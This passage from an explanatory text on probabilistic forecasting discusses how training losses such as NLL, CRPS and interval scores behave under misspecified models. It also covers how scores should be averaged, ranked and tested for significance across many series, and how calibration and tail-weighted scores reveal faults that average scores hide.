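### When the model has the wrong shape

The argument changes when no parameters make the model correct, because each score then settles on a different compromise. Suppose temperatures follow the t distribution from the earlier sections, with four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 2 °C, but the model can only output normal distributions. With unlimited data, every score finds the right mean. They disagree about the spread:

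| Training score | Standard deviation it chooses | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2.00 °C | 91.9% |
| CRPS | 1.67 °C | 87.6% |
| Interval score, 50% | 1.55 °C | 85.5% |
| Interval score, 90% | 1.83 °C | 90.0% |
| Interval score, 99% | 2.53 °C | 95.8% |

Training on the NLL gives a forecast with the true standard deviation, which the heavy tails inflate. Training on the CRPS gives a narrower forecast, because the CRPS puts more weight on the middle of the distribution. Training on an interval score gives exactly the right interval at the level it scores, but wrong intervals at other levels.

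Faulty data also make the scores produce different forecasts. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, but a broken sensor adds 20 °C to one reading in a hundred. Training on the NLL then gives a mean of 20.2 °C and a standard deviation of 2.82 °C, while training on the CRPS gives 20.04 and 2.04 °C, much closer to the true values. Zheng and Sun (2024) make this case for neural time-series models in *MVG-CRPS*, which extends the CRPS loss to several correlated series. *Scoring rule nets* likewise warns that maximum likelihood can overestimate the variance to an unacceptable degree. But if the readings near 40 °C are real, the CRPS-trained model has learned to ignore them, so some researchers add a penalty for poor tail calibration.

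Weather forecasters met this choice early. In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues introduced training on the CRPS in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. They took an ensemble of five weather forecasts for the Pacific Northwest and turned it into a normal distribution. The mean was a weighted sum of the five forecasts plus a constant, and the variance was a constant plus a multiple of the ensemble's variance. They fitted the coefficients on the previous 40 days by both methods. These are the results for surface temperature two days ahead:

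| Training score | CRPS | NLL | Coverage of the 66.7% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.615 | 2.490 | 72.7% | 5.92 |
| CRPS | 1.606 | 2.487 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

Training on the CRPS made the intervals 8% narrower and brought their coverage closer to nominal. It even gave a slightly better NLL on new days. But the differences in score were tiny, and smaller still for sea-level pressure. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that maximum likelihood "tends to favor overdispersive forecast PDFs". For years afterwards, many weather researchers routinely trained on the CRPS.

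Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) gave a different explanation in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*. They fitted similar models to temperatures at 11 places in central Europe. With a normal distribution, maximum likelihood again gave forecasts that were too wide. Training on the CRPS gave better forecasts in the centre of the distribution, but too many outcomes fell near the 5% and 95% quantiles, a sign that the tails had the wrong shape. When they switched to a Student's t distribution, calibration improved and the two training scores gave nearly the same forecasts. In simulations with the correct distribution, maximum likelihood was slightly more efficient, as the theory predicts.

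So the problem that seemed to come from maximum likelihood came largely from assuming a normal distribution. The t-distributed example above supports this reading. Its 66.7% interval would cover 75.7% of outcomes after training on the NLL and 68.2% after training on the CRPS, similar to the 72.7% and 68.6% in the real forecasts.

A simple way to check the assumed distribution is therefore to fit the model with both scores and compare the estimates. If the normal model is right, the two estimates of the standard deviation from 1,000 observations should typically differ by about 1%. In the t-distributed example they differ by 17%. A gap that large is a reason to change the distribution before choosing between the losses. One option is a mixture of several distributions. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (Jobst, 2024) uses such mixtures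 and allows either score as the loss.

### Fine-tuning TabPFN on different scores

Modern networks can output almost any shape, so a wrong distribution family should matter less. Landsgesell and colleagues tested whether the training score still makes a difference. They started from RealTabPFN-2.5, one of the foundation models in ScoringBench, and fine-tuned copies of it on different losses. Several belong to the energy family,

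E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. At β = 1 this is the CRPS. Larger values of β give more weight to large errors, and at β = 2 only the squared error of the mean remains.

Copies trained at a given β did not consistently rank best when evaluated at that β. The copy trained at β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every β, while copies trained at larger values were often outperformed at the value they were trained on. Similarly, across a wider set of losses, a model fine-tuned on a score didn't necessarily rank best under it. Fine-tuning on squared error reduced RMSE by only about 1% on average, and density-based scores improved less or got worse.

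Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the loss may interact with the length of training, the model's capacity and settings such as the learning rate, but they note that their experiments don't separate these causes. The results for the energy family are also ranks, which can change even when the scores barely differ.

The efficiency calculation above shows that such mismatches are possible even without optimisation problems, but it doesn't explain why β = 0.5 did so well. For a correct normal model, training at β = 0.5 has an efficiency of 90% for the mean and 75% for the standard deviation, both lower than for the CRPS. Perhaps real datasets contain enough outliers for the extra robustness to help, but nobody has shown this. In the meantime, it seems sensible to follow Landsgesell and colleagues in treating the training loss as a setting to tune. That means first choosing an evaluation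 score that suits the purpose of the forecast, then picking the training loss that does best on that score in held-out data.

### Training on quantiles and intervals

A model can also learn quantiles without assuming any distribution. Under the pinball loss, the gradient moves the predicted quantile up with size τ when the outcome is above it and down with size 1 − τ when the outcome is below it, regardless of the distance. For the upper end of a 90% interval, where τ = 0.95, the interval score multiplies these sizes by 20, giving 19 and 1.

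Ignoring distances makes the estimate robust but less precise. With 100 temperatures from the normal distribution in the example, the standard error of the 95% quantile is 0.42 °C if the model learns it directly from the pinball loss, and 0.31 °C if the model fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood and computes the quantile from it. The gap widens farther out in the tail, because so few outcomes lie beyond the quantile. But the direct method doesn't assume a distribution, so it avoids the error that comes from assuming the wrong one. In the t-distributed example, the normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood puts the upper end of a 99% interval at 25.2 °C. The true quantile is 26.5 °C, and more data would not correct the error.

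All forecasts with the same two quantiles get the same interval score, so training on one interval leaves the rest of the distribution undetermined. A network that outputs only those two quantiles has no other outputs that could be wrong, but it can't supply a median or the chance of frost. The problem is worse for a network that outputs a full histogram and trains only on the 90% interval score, because the rest of its histogram will reflect its initialization and architecture more than the data. Training on more quantile levels constrains the rest of the distribution.

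When a model predicts several quantiles, they can cross. Suppose it predicts a median of 20 + x and a 90% quantile of 22 + 2x, where x is some input. The lines meet at x = −2, and for any smaller x the predicted 90% quantile lies below the median. Two straight lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, and the quantiles predicted by a flexible network can cross too, especially where training data are sparse.

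Crossing is never worth keeping. The pinball loss equals max(q − y, 0) − τ(q − y), and only its second part depends on the level. If a model states a for level τ₁ and b for a higher level τ₂, but a is larger than b, swapping them lowers the total loss by exactly

(τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b),

whatever the outcome turns out to be. For a 90% interval whose ends cross by 1 °C, the swap improves the interval score by 18 °C. Sorting the quantiles after prediction is therefore always safe. A model can also rule out crossing by design if it outputs the lowest quantile and then a series of positive gaps.

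Decision trees can also use these losses to choose where to split the data. An ordinary regression tree chooses the splits that most reduce the squared error around each group's mean, so it can miss inputs that affect only the spread. Shashaani and colleagues simulated an outcome that is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 when the input is negative, and exponential with mean 1 when it is positive. With 1,000 cases, the squared error did not clearly indicate where to split, while the CRPS was lowest near the correct split point, zero.

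Shashaani and colleagues also prove that under any proper score, no split can raise the total training score, so the training score cannot be used to decide when to stop splitting. If a group contains ten outcomes and its 90% interval runs from the smallest to the largest, the interval covers all ten, but a new outcome has a 2/11 (18%) chance of falling outside it. They therefore set a minimum group size and prune the tree by cross-validation. In their tests, trees that used the interval score or the CRPS predicted well whatever the goal, and sometimes beat the standard trees even on squared error.

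### Weather models that learn from samples

For some models, the choice of loss is mostly practical. A machine-learning weather model can produce an ensemble by taking random noise as an extra input, so each run gives a different but plausible forecast. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (Frion, Drumetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a large shift towards these models, because ensembles have extended how far ahead the atmosphere can be usefully predicted. Such a model produces samples but no density, so it can be trained on the CRPS but not directly on the NLL.

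A model trained on the fair CRPS can learn the right spread from only two draws per case. If the outcome falls between the draws, training moves neither of them. Otherwise, it moves the nearer one towards the outcome.

Consider a draw at 22 °C. The loss pulls it up if the outcome is higher and the other draw is lower, and pushes it down if the outcome is lower and the other draw is higher. Write F for the forecast's distribution function and G for the true one. The average pull on a draw at x is then

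F(x)(1 − G(x)) − G(x)(1 − F(x)) = F(x) − G(x).

If the model puts too much probability below 22 °C, training moves its draws at 22 °C upwards on average, and if it puts too little there, training moves them downwards. The average movement is zero at every temperature only when F equals G. The model learns the whole distribution without computing a density, as long as its two draws are independent. The methods Roberts studied did not meet this condition.

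AIFS-CRPS, an ensemble model that Lang and colleagues at ECMWF described in 2024, is named after its loss, and Zheng and Sun cite that work as an example of fitting a model with the CRPS. But a model can score well on the CRPS without being trained on it. GenCast's results also include the CRPS, but GenCast is a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from weather states and has a different loss.

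## How should scores be averaged and compared across many forecasts?

Most evaluations cover more than one series. A retailer forecasts thousands of products, and an epidemic model forecasts every region of a country. When models are compared by their average CRPS or interval score across all series, a few series with large values can dominate the average.

Suppose two series have normally distributed outcomes, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with 100. Even if every forecast matches the true distribution, the second series makes up 99% of both the average CRPS and the average interval score. Now suppose two models always get the mean right. Model A states twice the true standard deviation for the first series and the correct one for the second. Model B states the correct standard deviation for the first series and one that is 10% too large for the second.

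| Score | Average excess, Model A | Average excess, Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.159 | 0.004 | B |
| CRPS | 0.046 | 0.067 | A |
| Interval score, 90% | 1.23 | 2.55 | A |

Model A's error is proportionally far larger than Model B's, but smaller in raw units. Recording the large series in hundreds would make both spreads 1, and Model B would then do better on all three scores. Model B has the better NLL in any units.

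Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a scoring rule locally scale invariant if a small error proportional to the true spread receives the same penalty whatever the spread is. The CRPS lacks this property, so forecasts of quantities with a large spread can dominate its average. When they fitted a model to pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the 20 or so busiest segments halved the average CRPS. In simulated series with changing volatility, comparing average CRPS identified the true model over slightly wrong ones considerably less often than comparing average NLL did, because the volatile periods dominated the CRPS and the data from calm periods had little influence.

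Sometimes large series should dominate the average score. If every missing hospital bed does equal harm, a region that needs 1,000 beds matters more than one that needs ten. Bolin and Wallin give a similar example with disease counts, where weighting every county equally would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one.

### Dividing by a scale factor or a baseline

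The simplest way to average scores across series of different scales is to divide each series' scores by a number that reflects its scale, such as its average in the training data or its average change from one period to the next. The score stays proper if the evaluator fixes this number before the outcomes are known and uses it for every model. But no choice of number suits every series. The training average is too small for a series that has grown since, and the average change is tiny for a product that rarely sells, which gives that product too much weight in the overall score.

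Dividing each score by the outcome can reward misstated probabilities. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 10 or 100. A day with sales of 10 then counts ten times as much as a day with sales of 100, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving 10 a probability of 10/11 instead of one half. Dividing by the forecast's own standard deviation can reward forecasts that are too wide. For a normal outcome, the expected CRPS divided by the stated standard deviation keeps falling however wide the forecast becomes.

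A skill score compares the model with a baseline, for example

skill = 1 − (model's average score) / (baseline's average score).

A skill of 0.2 means that the model's loss is 20% lower than the baseline's. Skill scores are in general improper because the denominator, the baseline's loss, depends on the outcomes. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this but describes the practice as established and largely unproblematic. Computing one ratio over a long test set is reasonable, since the baseline's average loss hardly varies and is the same for all models, but it is less reasonable to compute a ratio for each short series and then average the ratios.

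Corani and colleagues show that the geometric mean of CRPS ratios can favor the wrong forecast when test sets are small. They compared the true distribution, a standard normal, with a normal forecast whose standard deviation was only 0.85. On test sets of four outcomes, the geometric mean of the ratios was 0.995, which makes the wrong forecast look slightly better than the truth. With 28 outcomes it was 1.005, which correctly favors the true distribution.

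Ratios help compare models when some forecasts are missing. For each pair of models, the R package scoringutils, by Bosse and colleagues, divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the cases that both forecast. It then gives each model the geometric mean of its ratios. This requires all the scores to have the same sign, but the NLL can be positive or negative.

### Scoring logarithms, or scaling the CRPS itself

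Another remedy is to take the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS. The score then measures roughly relative error, and it remains proper because the transformation simply redefines what the model forecasts. (Taking the logarithm of the CRPS afterwards is improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best under the logarithm of the weighted interval score.)

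Taking logarithms makes scores similar across series of different sizes only if spread grows in proportion to level. The growth was nearly proportional in the European Covid-19 Forecast Hub. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, a tenfold increase in the predicted number raised the WIS about 7.5-fold. After the log transformation, the average scores for forecasts of 10 and of 100,000 cases were within a factor of about two of each other.

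The transformation also changes which mistakes affect the score most. On the original scale, models lost most by predicting further growth after a peak, whereas on the log scale they lost more by missing the start of a wave, when numbers were still low. The order of the seven models on a single forecast mostly stayed the same. Their relative skill over many forecasts changed considerably, but the Hub's ensemble remained first.

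Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. The number added affects how much weight each country gets. Adding 0.001 instead of 1 gave the smallest countries the most weight, and adding a very large number restored the original weighting.

Bolin and Wallin instead change the score. Let D = E|X − X′| be the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Their scaled CRPS, written as a loss, is

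SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / D + ½ log D.

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own it would reward very wide forecasts, and the logarithm prevents that. To see that the balance is right, let D₀ be the same average distance for the true distribution. Because the CRPS is proper, the expected value of |X − y| is at least ½(D + D₀), so the expected SCRPS is at least

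½ (1 + D₀/D + log D).

This is lowest at D = D₀, where it equals the true distribution's expected score. Multiplying the units by 100 does not change the first term and adds ½ log 100 to every model's score, so differences between models stay the same, as they do under the NLL. In the two-series example, Model B has an average excess of 0.002 and Model A has 0.069.

Like the ordinary CRPS, the scaled CRPS needs only draws from the forecast. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to extremes such as heavy rainfall. But the scaled CRPS no longer has the outcome's units, and it is undefined for a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all agree, because D is then zero. Switching to it to balance the series also changes the penalty for errors in width. Of the two earlier forecasts that were too wide and too narrow by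 a factor of 1.41, the narrow one scored better under the CRPS, but the wide one scores better under the scaled CRPS, with an excess of 0.039 against 0.051 for the narrow one.

### Mean scores, ranks and win rates

An evaluator can compare models by their average rank across series or by their win rate, the share of series on which each model comes first. Corani and colleagues found that these methods can rank a wrong forecast above the true one, however many series there are, even though ranks seem to avoid the scale problem.

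This happens because the scores are skewed, with most outcomes giving a small loss and a few giving a huge one. The skew is greatest for intervals and quantiles at high levels.

In the simulation, the true 99% quantile is 2.33, and the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.85 puts it at 1.98. The lower quantile's pinball loss is 0.0035 smaller when the outcome is below both quantiles, and 0.35 larger, or 99 times as much, when the outcome is above both. Its expected loss is 8% higher. But 91% of test sets with four outcomes contain none above 1.98, and the wrong forecast scores better on all of those.

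| Outcomes per test set | Mean rank, true forecast | Mean rank, too narrow | Lower mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 | Too narrow |
| 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 | Too narrow |
| 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 | True |

Corani and colleagues used 100,000 test sets of each length, so chance doesn't explain the result. The mean score was right at every length. A rank records only which model did better on a series, so the mean rank of two models shows whether the median difference favours one of them, but propriety concerns the mean. Comparing the models' median scores fails in the same way. Adding more series only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise, whereas longer series help because each series' average moves closer to its expected value.

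Under the CRPS, the mean rank was right even with four outcomes, but ranking can favor narrow forecasts under the CRPS too. On a single outcome, the narrow forecast beats the true one 56% of the time under the CRPS and 64% of the time under the NLL. Buchweitz and colleagues averaged ranks on single forecasts in their Covid-19 comparison, which probably helped the narrow forecasters, and more so under the NLL. The wide forecasters placed better under the NLL despite this likely bias.

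The same conflict appears in real sales data. Corani and colleagues compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial model on the 30,490 individual product series of the M5 competition, with up to 28 test days each. The Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, while the negative binomial allows a larger variance and so gives more probability to sudden spikes in demand.

| Score | Mean scaled score prefers | Mean rank prefers |
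|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Negative binomial | Negative binomial |
| 75% and 83.5% quantiles | Poisson | Poisson |
| 97.5% quantile | Negative binomial | Poisson on short test sets, negative binomial on longer ones |
| 99.5% quantile | Negative binomial | Poisson |

Nobody knows the true distribution of these sales, but Corani and colleagues take the negative binomial to be the right choice for the high quantiles because the mean rank moves towards it as test sets lengthen, and because earlier work on irregular demand supports it. The negative binomial also had the best mean scaled score at every test length with each of three scale factors. They recommend the mean scaled score over ranks, and advise checking at least two scale factors.

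Ranks still have advantages. They need no scale factor, and a single corrupted series can't decide the result, whereas one enormous scaled score can. Long test sets also remove most of the danger of using ranks. ScoringBench, which reports mean ranks, has up to 600 test cases per fold, so a correct 90% interval misses about 60 times in each full-sized fold. Win rates, which some forecasting benchmarks report, are also useful for showing how often a model comes first.

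Ranks don't measure the size of a win, and they depend on which other models are compared. Suppose A beats B on three of five series. If a third model, C, comes last on those three and between B and A on the other two, A's mean rank goes from 1.4 to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B then ranks ahead of A, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

### One far outcome

The mean has the opposite weakness, because one outlier can decide which model has the better average NLL, as the temperature example showed. In a typical test set of 100 days, a single reading of 31 °C is enough to put a model with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C ahead of one with the correct value of 2 °C, even though the first model's expected NLL is 0.043 higher per day. The correct model still has the better average CRPS.

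Dropping the 31 °C day favours models that assign such days almost no probability. If evaluators routinely dropped the 5% of days farthest from the mean, the standard deviation with the best average NLL would fall from 2 to 1.74 °C. Dropping an outcome is defensible if the station's log records a broken sensor, because that reason doesn't depend on the forecasts. Otherwise it is better to report the average with and without the day, and to say that the ranking depends on it.

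In the European Hub study, Bosse and colleagues removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, fewer than 0.2% for each model, because these dominated the averages and obscured the effect of the log scale. They say that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts, since a user of the model would have received them.

Another option is a bounded version of the CRPS, in which Bolin and Wallin cap the distances between draws and outcome, and between two draws, at some limit c. This version remains proper, unlike the capped logarithmic score in the FluSight contest. In a simulation with one corrupted observation out of 100 or 200, the true model scored best more often under the bounded version than under the ordinary CRPS. But c is in the outcome's units, so the cap does little to limit the effect of outliers in a series whose spread is far smaller than c.

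### Is the difference more than luck?

To test a difference between two models, start from the paired differences

dᵢ = S(Fᵢ, yᵢ) − S(Gᵢ, yᵢ),

where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the two forecasts for the same case. Pairing removes the luck that both models share. In the temperature example, the daily NLL varies with a standard deviation of 0.71 for one model and 0.45 for the other, but their difference varies by only 0.25. After 100 independent days, the average difference of 0.043 has a standard error of 0.025. That isn't quite significant at the usual 5% level, although one of the models is exactly right.

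Forecasts made on consecutive days are seldom independent. The Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, allows for this. With n differences and average d̄, it computes

DM = √n · d̄ / σ̂,

and finds a significant difference if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Here σ̂² estimates the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus twice the covariances between differences one day apart, two days apart and so on. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary one, and 300 days are worth 100 independent ones.

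The test fails when the dependence is too strong for the sample size. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) simulated 50 forecasts from each of two equally accurate methods. With a common choice of σ̂, a test that should give 5% false positives gave 5.5% when the underlying predictor had no autocorrelation, 35% when its autocorrelation was 0.9 and 83% when it was 0.99. When one method was better, the test detected the difference 89% of the time without autocorrelation. With an autocorrelation of 0.85, it rejected equality 22% of the time, about as often as when the methods were equal.

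Crude baselines are especially likely to cause this, because their errors persist. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. One quarter ahead, the model's average squared error was 0.135 and the constant forecast's was 1.418, yet they report that the test failed to reject equal accuracy at short horizons. They suggest first checking whether the differences drift like a random walk. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) runs such a check before its Diebold-Mariano tests.

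Forecasts for different places on the same date also depend on each other. A model that misses a new wave will miss it in many regions at once, so 50 regions on 100 dates are not 5,000 independent cases. The scoringutils paper suggests averaging the scores for each date first, which leaves 100 differences and makes the test more conservative. Corani and colleagues note that with very large datasets, even trivial differences tend to be significant under the Diebold-Mariano test. The size of the difference should therefore appear beside the p-value.

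### When only the misses carry information

If an outcome falls inside both models' intervals, the difference in interval score is the difference in width, which was known before the outcome. Only misses add information, and a correct 99% interval has about two or three misses in a year of 250 trading days.

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that the Diebold-Mariano test is biased towards the narrower interval when few misses are expected. He simulated pairs of 99% intervals with equal expected scores. With 250 normally distributed outcomes, the narrower interval came out significantly better in 12% of samples, when the rate should have been 2.5%. With heavier tails, the rate was 18.6%. This happens because the narrower interval scores slightly better on most days, and the rare days when the wider one scores better may not have happened yet. Ranks are misleading for the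 same reason. The test's error rate was more than twice what it should be in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses.

Standard small-sample corrections barely helped, but a bootstrap did much better. It resamples the differences many times and uses the resulting distribution of the test statistic instead of the normal distribution, so it reflects the skewness of the differences. With the bootstrap, the error rate stayed at or below 3.6% in all designs but the smallest.

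Coelho found the same tendency in forecasts of how large the worst 2.5% of daily losses would be for seven stock indices. In 250-day windows, 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on all other days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model.

### Checking the scores as they arrive

An ordinary significance test is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks the scores every week and stops at the first significant result will find false differences far too often. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use confidence sequences instead. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for the average score difference after every forecast, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value.

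The method works like a bet. A gambler starts with one unit and stakes part of it on each round, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the first forecaster is no better than the second. In that case, the gambler's wealth has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting lasts, so reaching 20 units is evidence that the first forecaster is better. Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 baseball games, comparing the Brier scores of the website FiveThirtyEight with those of Las Vegas betting odds. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the sequence showed that the betting odds were better on average.

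Their main results require scores with a known upper limit, which the NLL, the CRPS and the interval score don't have. Coelho solves this for the interval score by using the fact that, once both models' intervals are fixed, their scores can differ only by a limited amount, however extreme the outcome. The resulting confidence sequence requires no assumption about the distribution of the outcomes, but it needs two to three times as many forecasts as the Diebold-Mariano test to reach the same power.

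In one comparison on 105 pairs of 99% interval forecasts for electricity prices, road traffic and other series, the Diebold-Mariano test found a significant difference in 54% of pairs and the confidence sequence in 18%. When the methods were applied only to the first half of each series, the Diebold-Mariano test gave 49 significant results, and 10% of them pointed the opposite way from the second half. None of the confidence sequence's 15 significant results did.

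## What do all three scores miss?

A significance test can show that one model has a better average score than another, but not why. The worse model may have little information about tomorrow, its forecasts may run too high, or it may be overconfident. These faults need different fixes, but the average score combines their effects into one number.

### Splitting an average into three parts

The earlier split of the interval score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty follows a recipe that Murphy introduced for the Brier score in 1973 and that works for other scores too. Replace each forecast with the distribution that outcomes really follow when the model makes that forecast. Then compute three average scores: S for the original forecasts, S_C for these recalibrated ones, and S_R for a forecaster who always states the long-run distribution of outcomes. The parts are

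miscalibration = S − S_C, discrimination = S_R − S_C, uncertainty = S_R.

As before, the score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and uncertainty is the same for every model.

Suppose each day's mean temperature is normally distributed around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the actual temperature varies around that mean by another 2 °C. Three quite different forecasts then have the same expected CRPS:

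| Forecast | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution every day | 1.60 °C | 0 | 0 | 1.60 °C |
| The day's mean, stated with certainty | 1.60 °C | 0.47 °C | 0.47 °C | 1.60 °C |
| Right spread, centred 1.85 °C too high | 1.60 °C | 0.47 °C | 0.47 °C | 1.60 °C |

Adding the right spread to the second forecast, or subtracting 1.85 °C from the third, would lower its CRPS to 1.13 °C. No correction helps the first forecaster, who needs better information about each day.

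With real data, the recalibrated forecasts are hard to estimate. Most models never produce exactly the same distribution twice, so only one outcome follows each forecast. Recalibrating to that single outcome gives a perfect score, and the whole CRPS then counts as miscalibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by assuming that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, which allows similar cases to be pooled. For one-day rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, a raw weather ensemble had a CRPS of 0.75 mm, of which this method attributes 0.34 mm to miscalibration. Three older methods give 0.18, 0.16 and 0.08 mm for the same forecasts, so miscalibration estimates are comparable between models only if they come from the same method.

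The split can still be informative. At four European airports and cities, the raw ensembles discriminated very well but were poorly calibrated. Statistical corrections improved the CRPS, but those that assumed a fixed distribution shape kept more of the discrimination, while flexible ones were better calibrated. In a comparison on machine-learning datasets, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off, also discriminated well but was poorly calibrated.

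This method doesn't work for the NLL, because the recalibrated forecasts it produces are step functions, which have no density. The logarithmic score can be split for yes-or-no events, but the miscalibration part may be infinite, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports for one set of solar flare forecasts.

### Histograms and subgroups

The second and third forecasts in the table have the same values for all three parts, so the split can't distinguish overconfidence from bias. A histogram of the F(y) values from the first section's calibration check can tell them apart. These values are known as probability integral transforms, or PITs. If the forecast is right, the outcome is at or below the u-quantile with probability u, so the PITs should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

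When the forecast is 1.85 °C too high, 36% of the PIT values fall below 0.1 and only 1.4% fall above 0.9. When the forecaster claims certainty, half the values are 0 and half are 1. Milder overconfidence makes the histogram of PIT values U-shaped, and forecasts that are too wide give it a hump in the middle.

But, as the first section showed, the long-run forecast produces a flat histogram too. So can a forecaster who is wrong every day. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, recall an example in which the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1. The forecaster mixes the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. Put the true mean at zero, and let a be the u-quantile of the upward version,

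F₊(y) = ½Φ(y) + ½Φ(y − 1).

The downward version is the same curve moved one unit to the left, so its u-quantile is a − 1. The PIT is at most u with probability Φ(a) for the upward version and Φ(a − 1) for the downward version. These probabilities average to F₊(a) = u, so the histogram is flat.

Her 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes after each kind of shift, so the fault shows only in where the misses fall. After an upward shift, about 9% of outcomes lie below the interval and 1% above it, and after a downward shift the proportions are reversed.

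Checking coverage within subgroups reveals other faults that don't show up in the overall histogram. The long-run forecaster's 90% intervals cover 98% of outcomes on days whose mean is 20 °C, but only 63% on days whose mean is 24 °C. This check only detects problems related to the chosen groups, and coverage estimates from small groups are noisy. With 100 cases, the estimated coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of three percentage points. Among 20 groups, about one can be expected to look wrong at the 5% level even if all the intervals are correct.

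The groups must also depend only on things known before the outcome, such as the season or the forecast itself. Grouping by the outcome can make a correct model look bad.

### Scoring only the extreme cases

People tend to ask about forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. Its managers want to know whether the forecast predicted it. Evaluating a model only on such days seems sensible if those are the ones that matter.

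Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this problem with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. The outcomes have a long-run mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and a third of the variance is predictable. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and the "extremist" knows it too but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The last two columns use only the outcomes above 1.64, about the highest 5%.

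| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | NLL, all cases | CRPS, extremes only | NLL, extremes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

Luck usually contributes to very high outcomes, so even a perfect forecast tends to be too low on those days. The extremist scores best on those days because the evaluation leaves out her false alarms. The effect is weaker when outcomes are highly predictable, because less luck is involved.

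Dropping the ordinary cases is the same as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. If outcomes have density g, the expected weighted score is

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score for outcomes whose density is proportional to w(y)g(y). Because S is proper, the best forecast is that density rather than g. In the original temperature example, with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, scoring only the days above 24 °C would reward a forecaster for putting all her probability above 24 °C every day, even though the true chance of exceeding 24 °C is 2.3%.

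Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model with changing volatility had a better CRPS than a simple autoregression, 0.292 against 0.330. On roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simple model had a slightly better CRPS, 0.654 against 0.659, and a much better NLL. For inflation, scoring only the quarters with high inflation led to the absurd result that all four models looked better at forecasting four quarters ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

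### Weighted scores that stay proper

There are safe ways to emphasise a region. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

Here H is the outcome's step function, as before. The weight at each threshold is fixed in advance, so the true probability still minimises the expected squared error there, and the sum remains proper. With a weight of 1 above 24 °C and 0 below, a forecaster who always predicts extreme heat receives a penalty on every ordinary day. The quantile-weighted version works in the same way on the pinball form,

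2 ∫₀¹ v(τ) L(q_τ, y) dτ,

where v(τ) might emphasise levels near 1. In the simulation above, the threshold-weighted CRPS for values over 1.64 is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

Simple weighting leaves out the penalty for false alarms, so the logarithmic score needs an extra term. Diks and colleagues proposed the censored likelihood score in 2011, which includes one. If the outcome is above the threshold, the score is the ordinary NLL. Otherwise it is the extra term, which is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to values below the threshold.

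Weighting a score towards the tail doesn't add observations there. Lerch and colleagues drew 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a forecast that was half right about the tail with one whose tail was too light. As they raised the threshold, significance tests on the weighted scores increasingly favoured the light-tailed forecast. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast put above it, and the forecast that put less there scores better. In general, tests on weighted scores weren't consistently better at identifying the superior forecast than tests on the ordinary CRPS and NLL.

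### Two forecasts with different tails and nearly the same score

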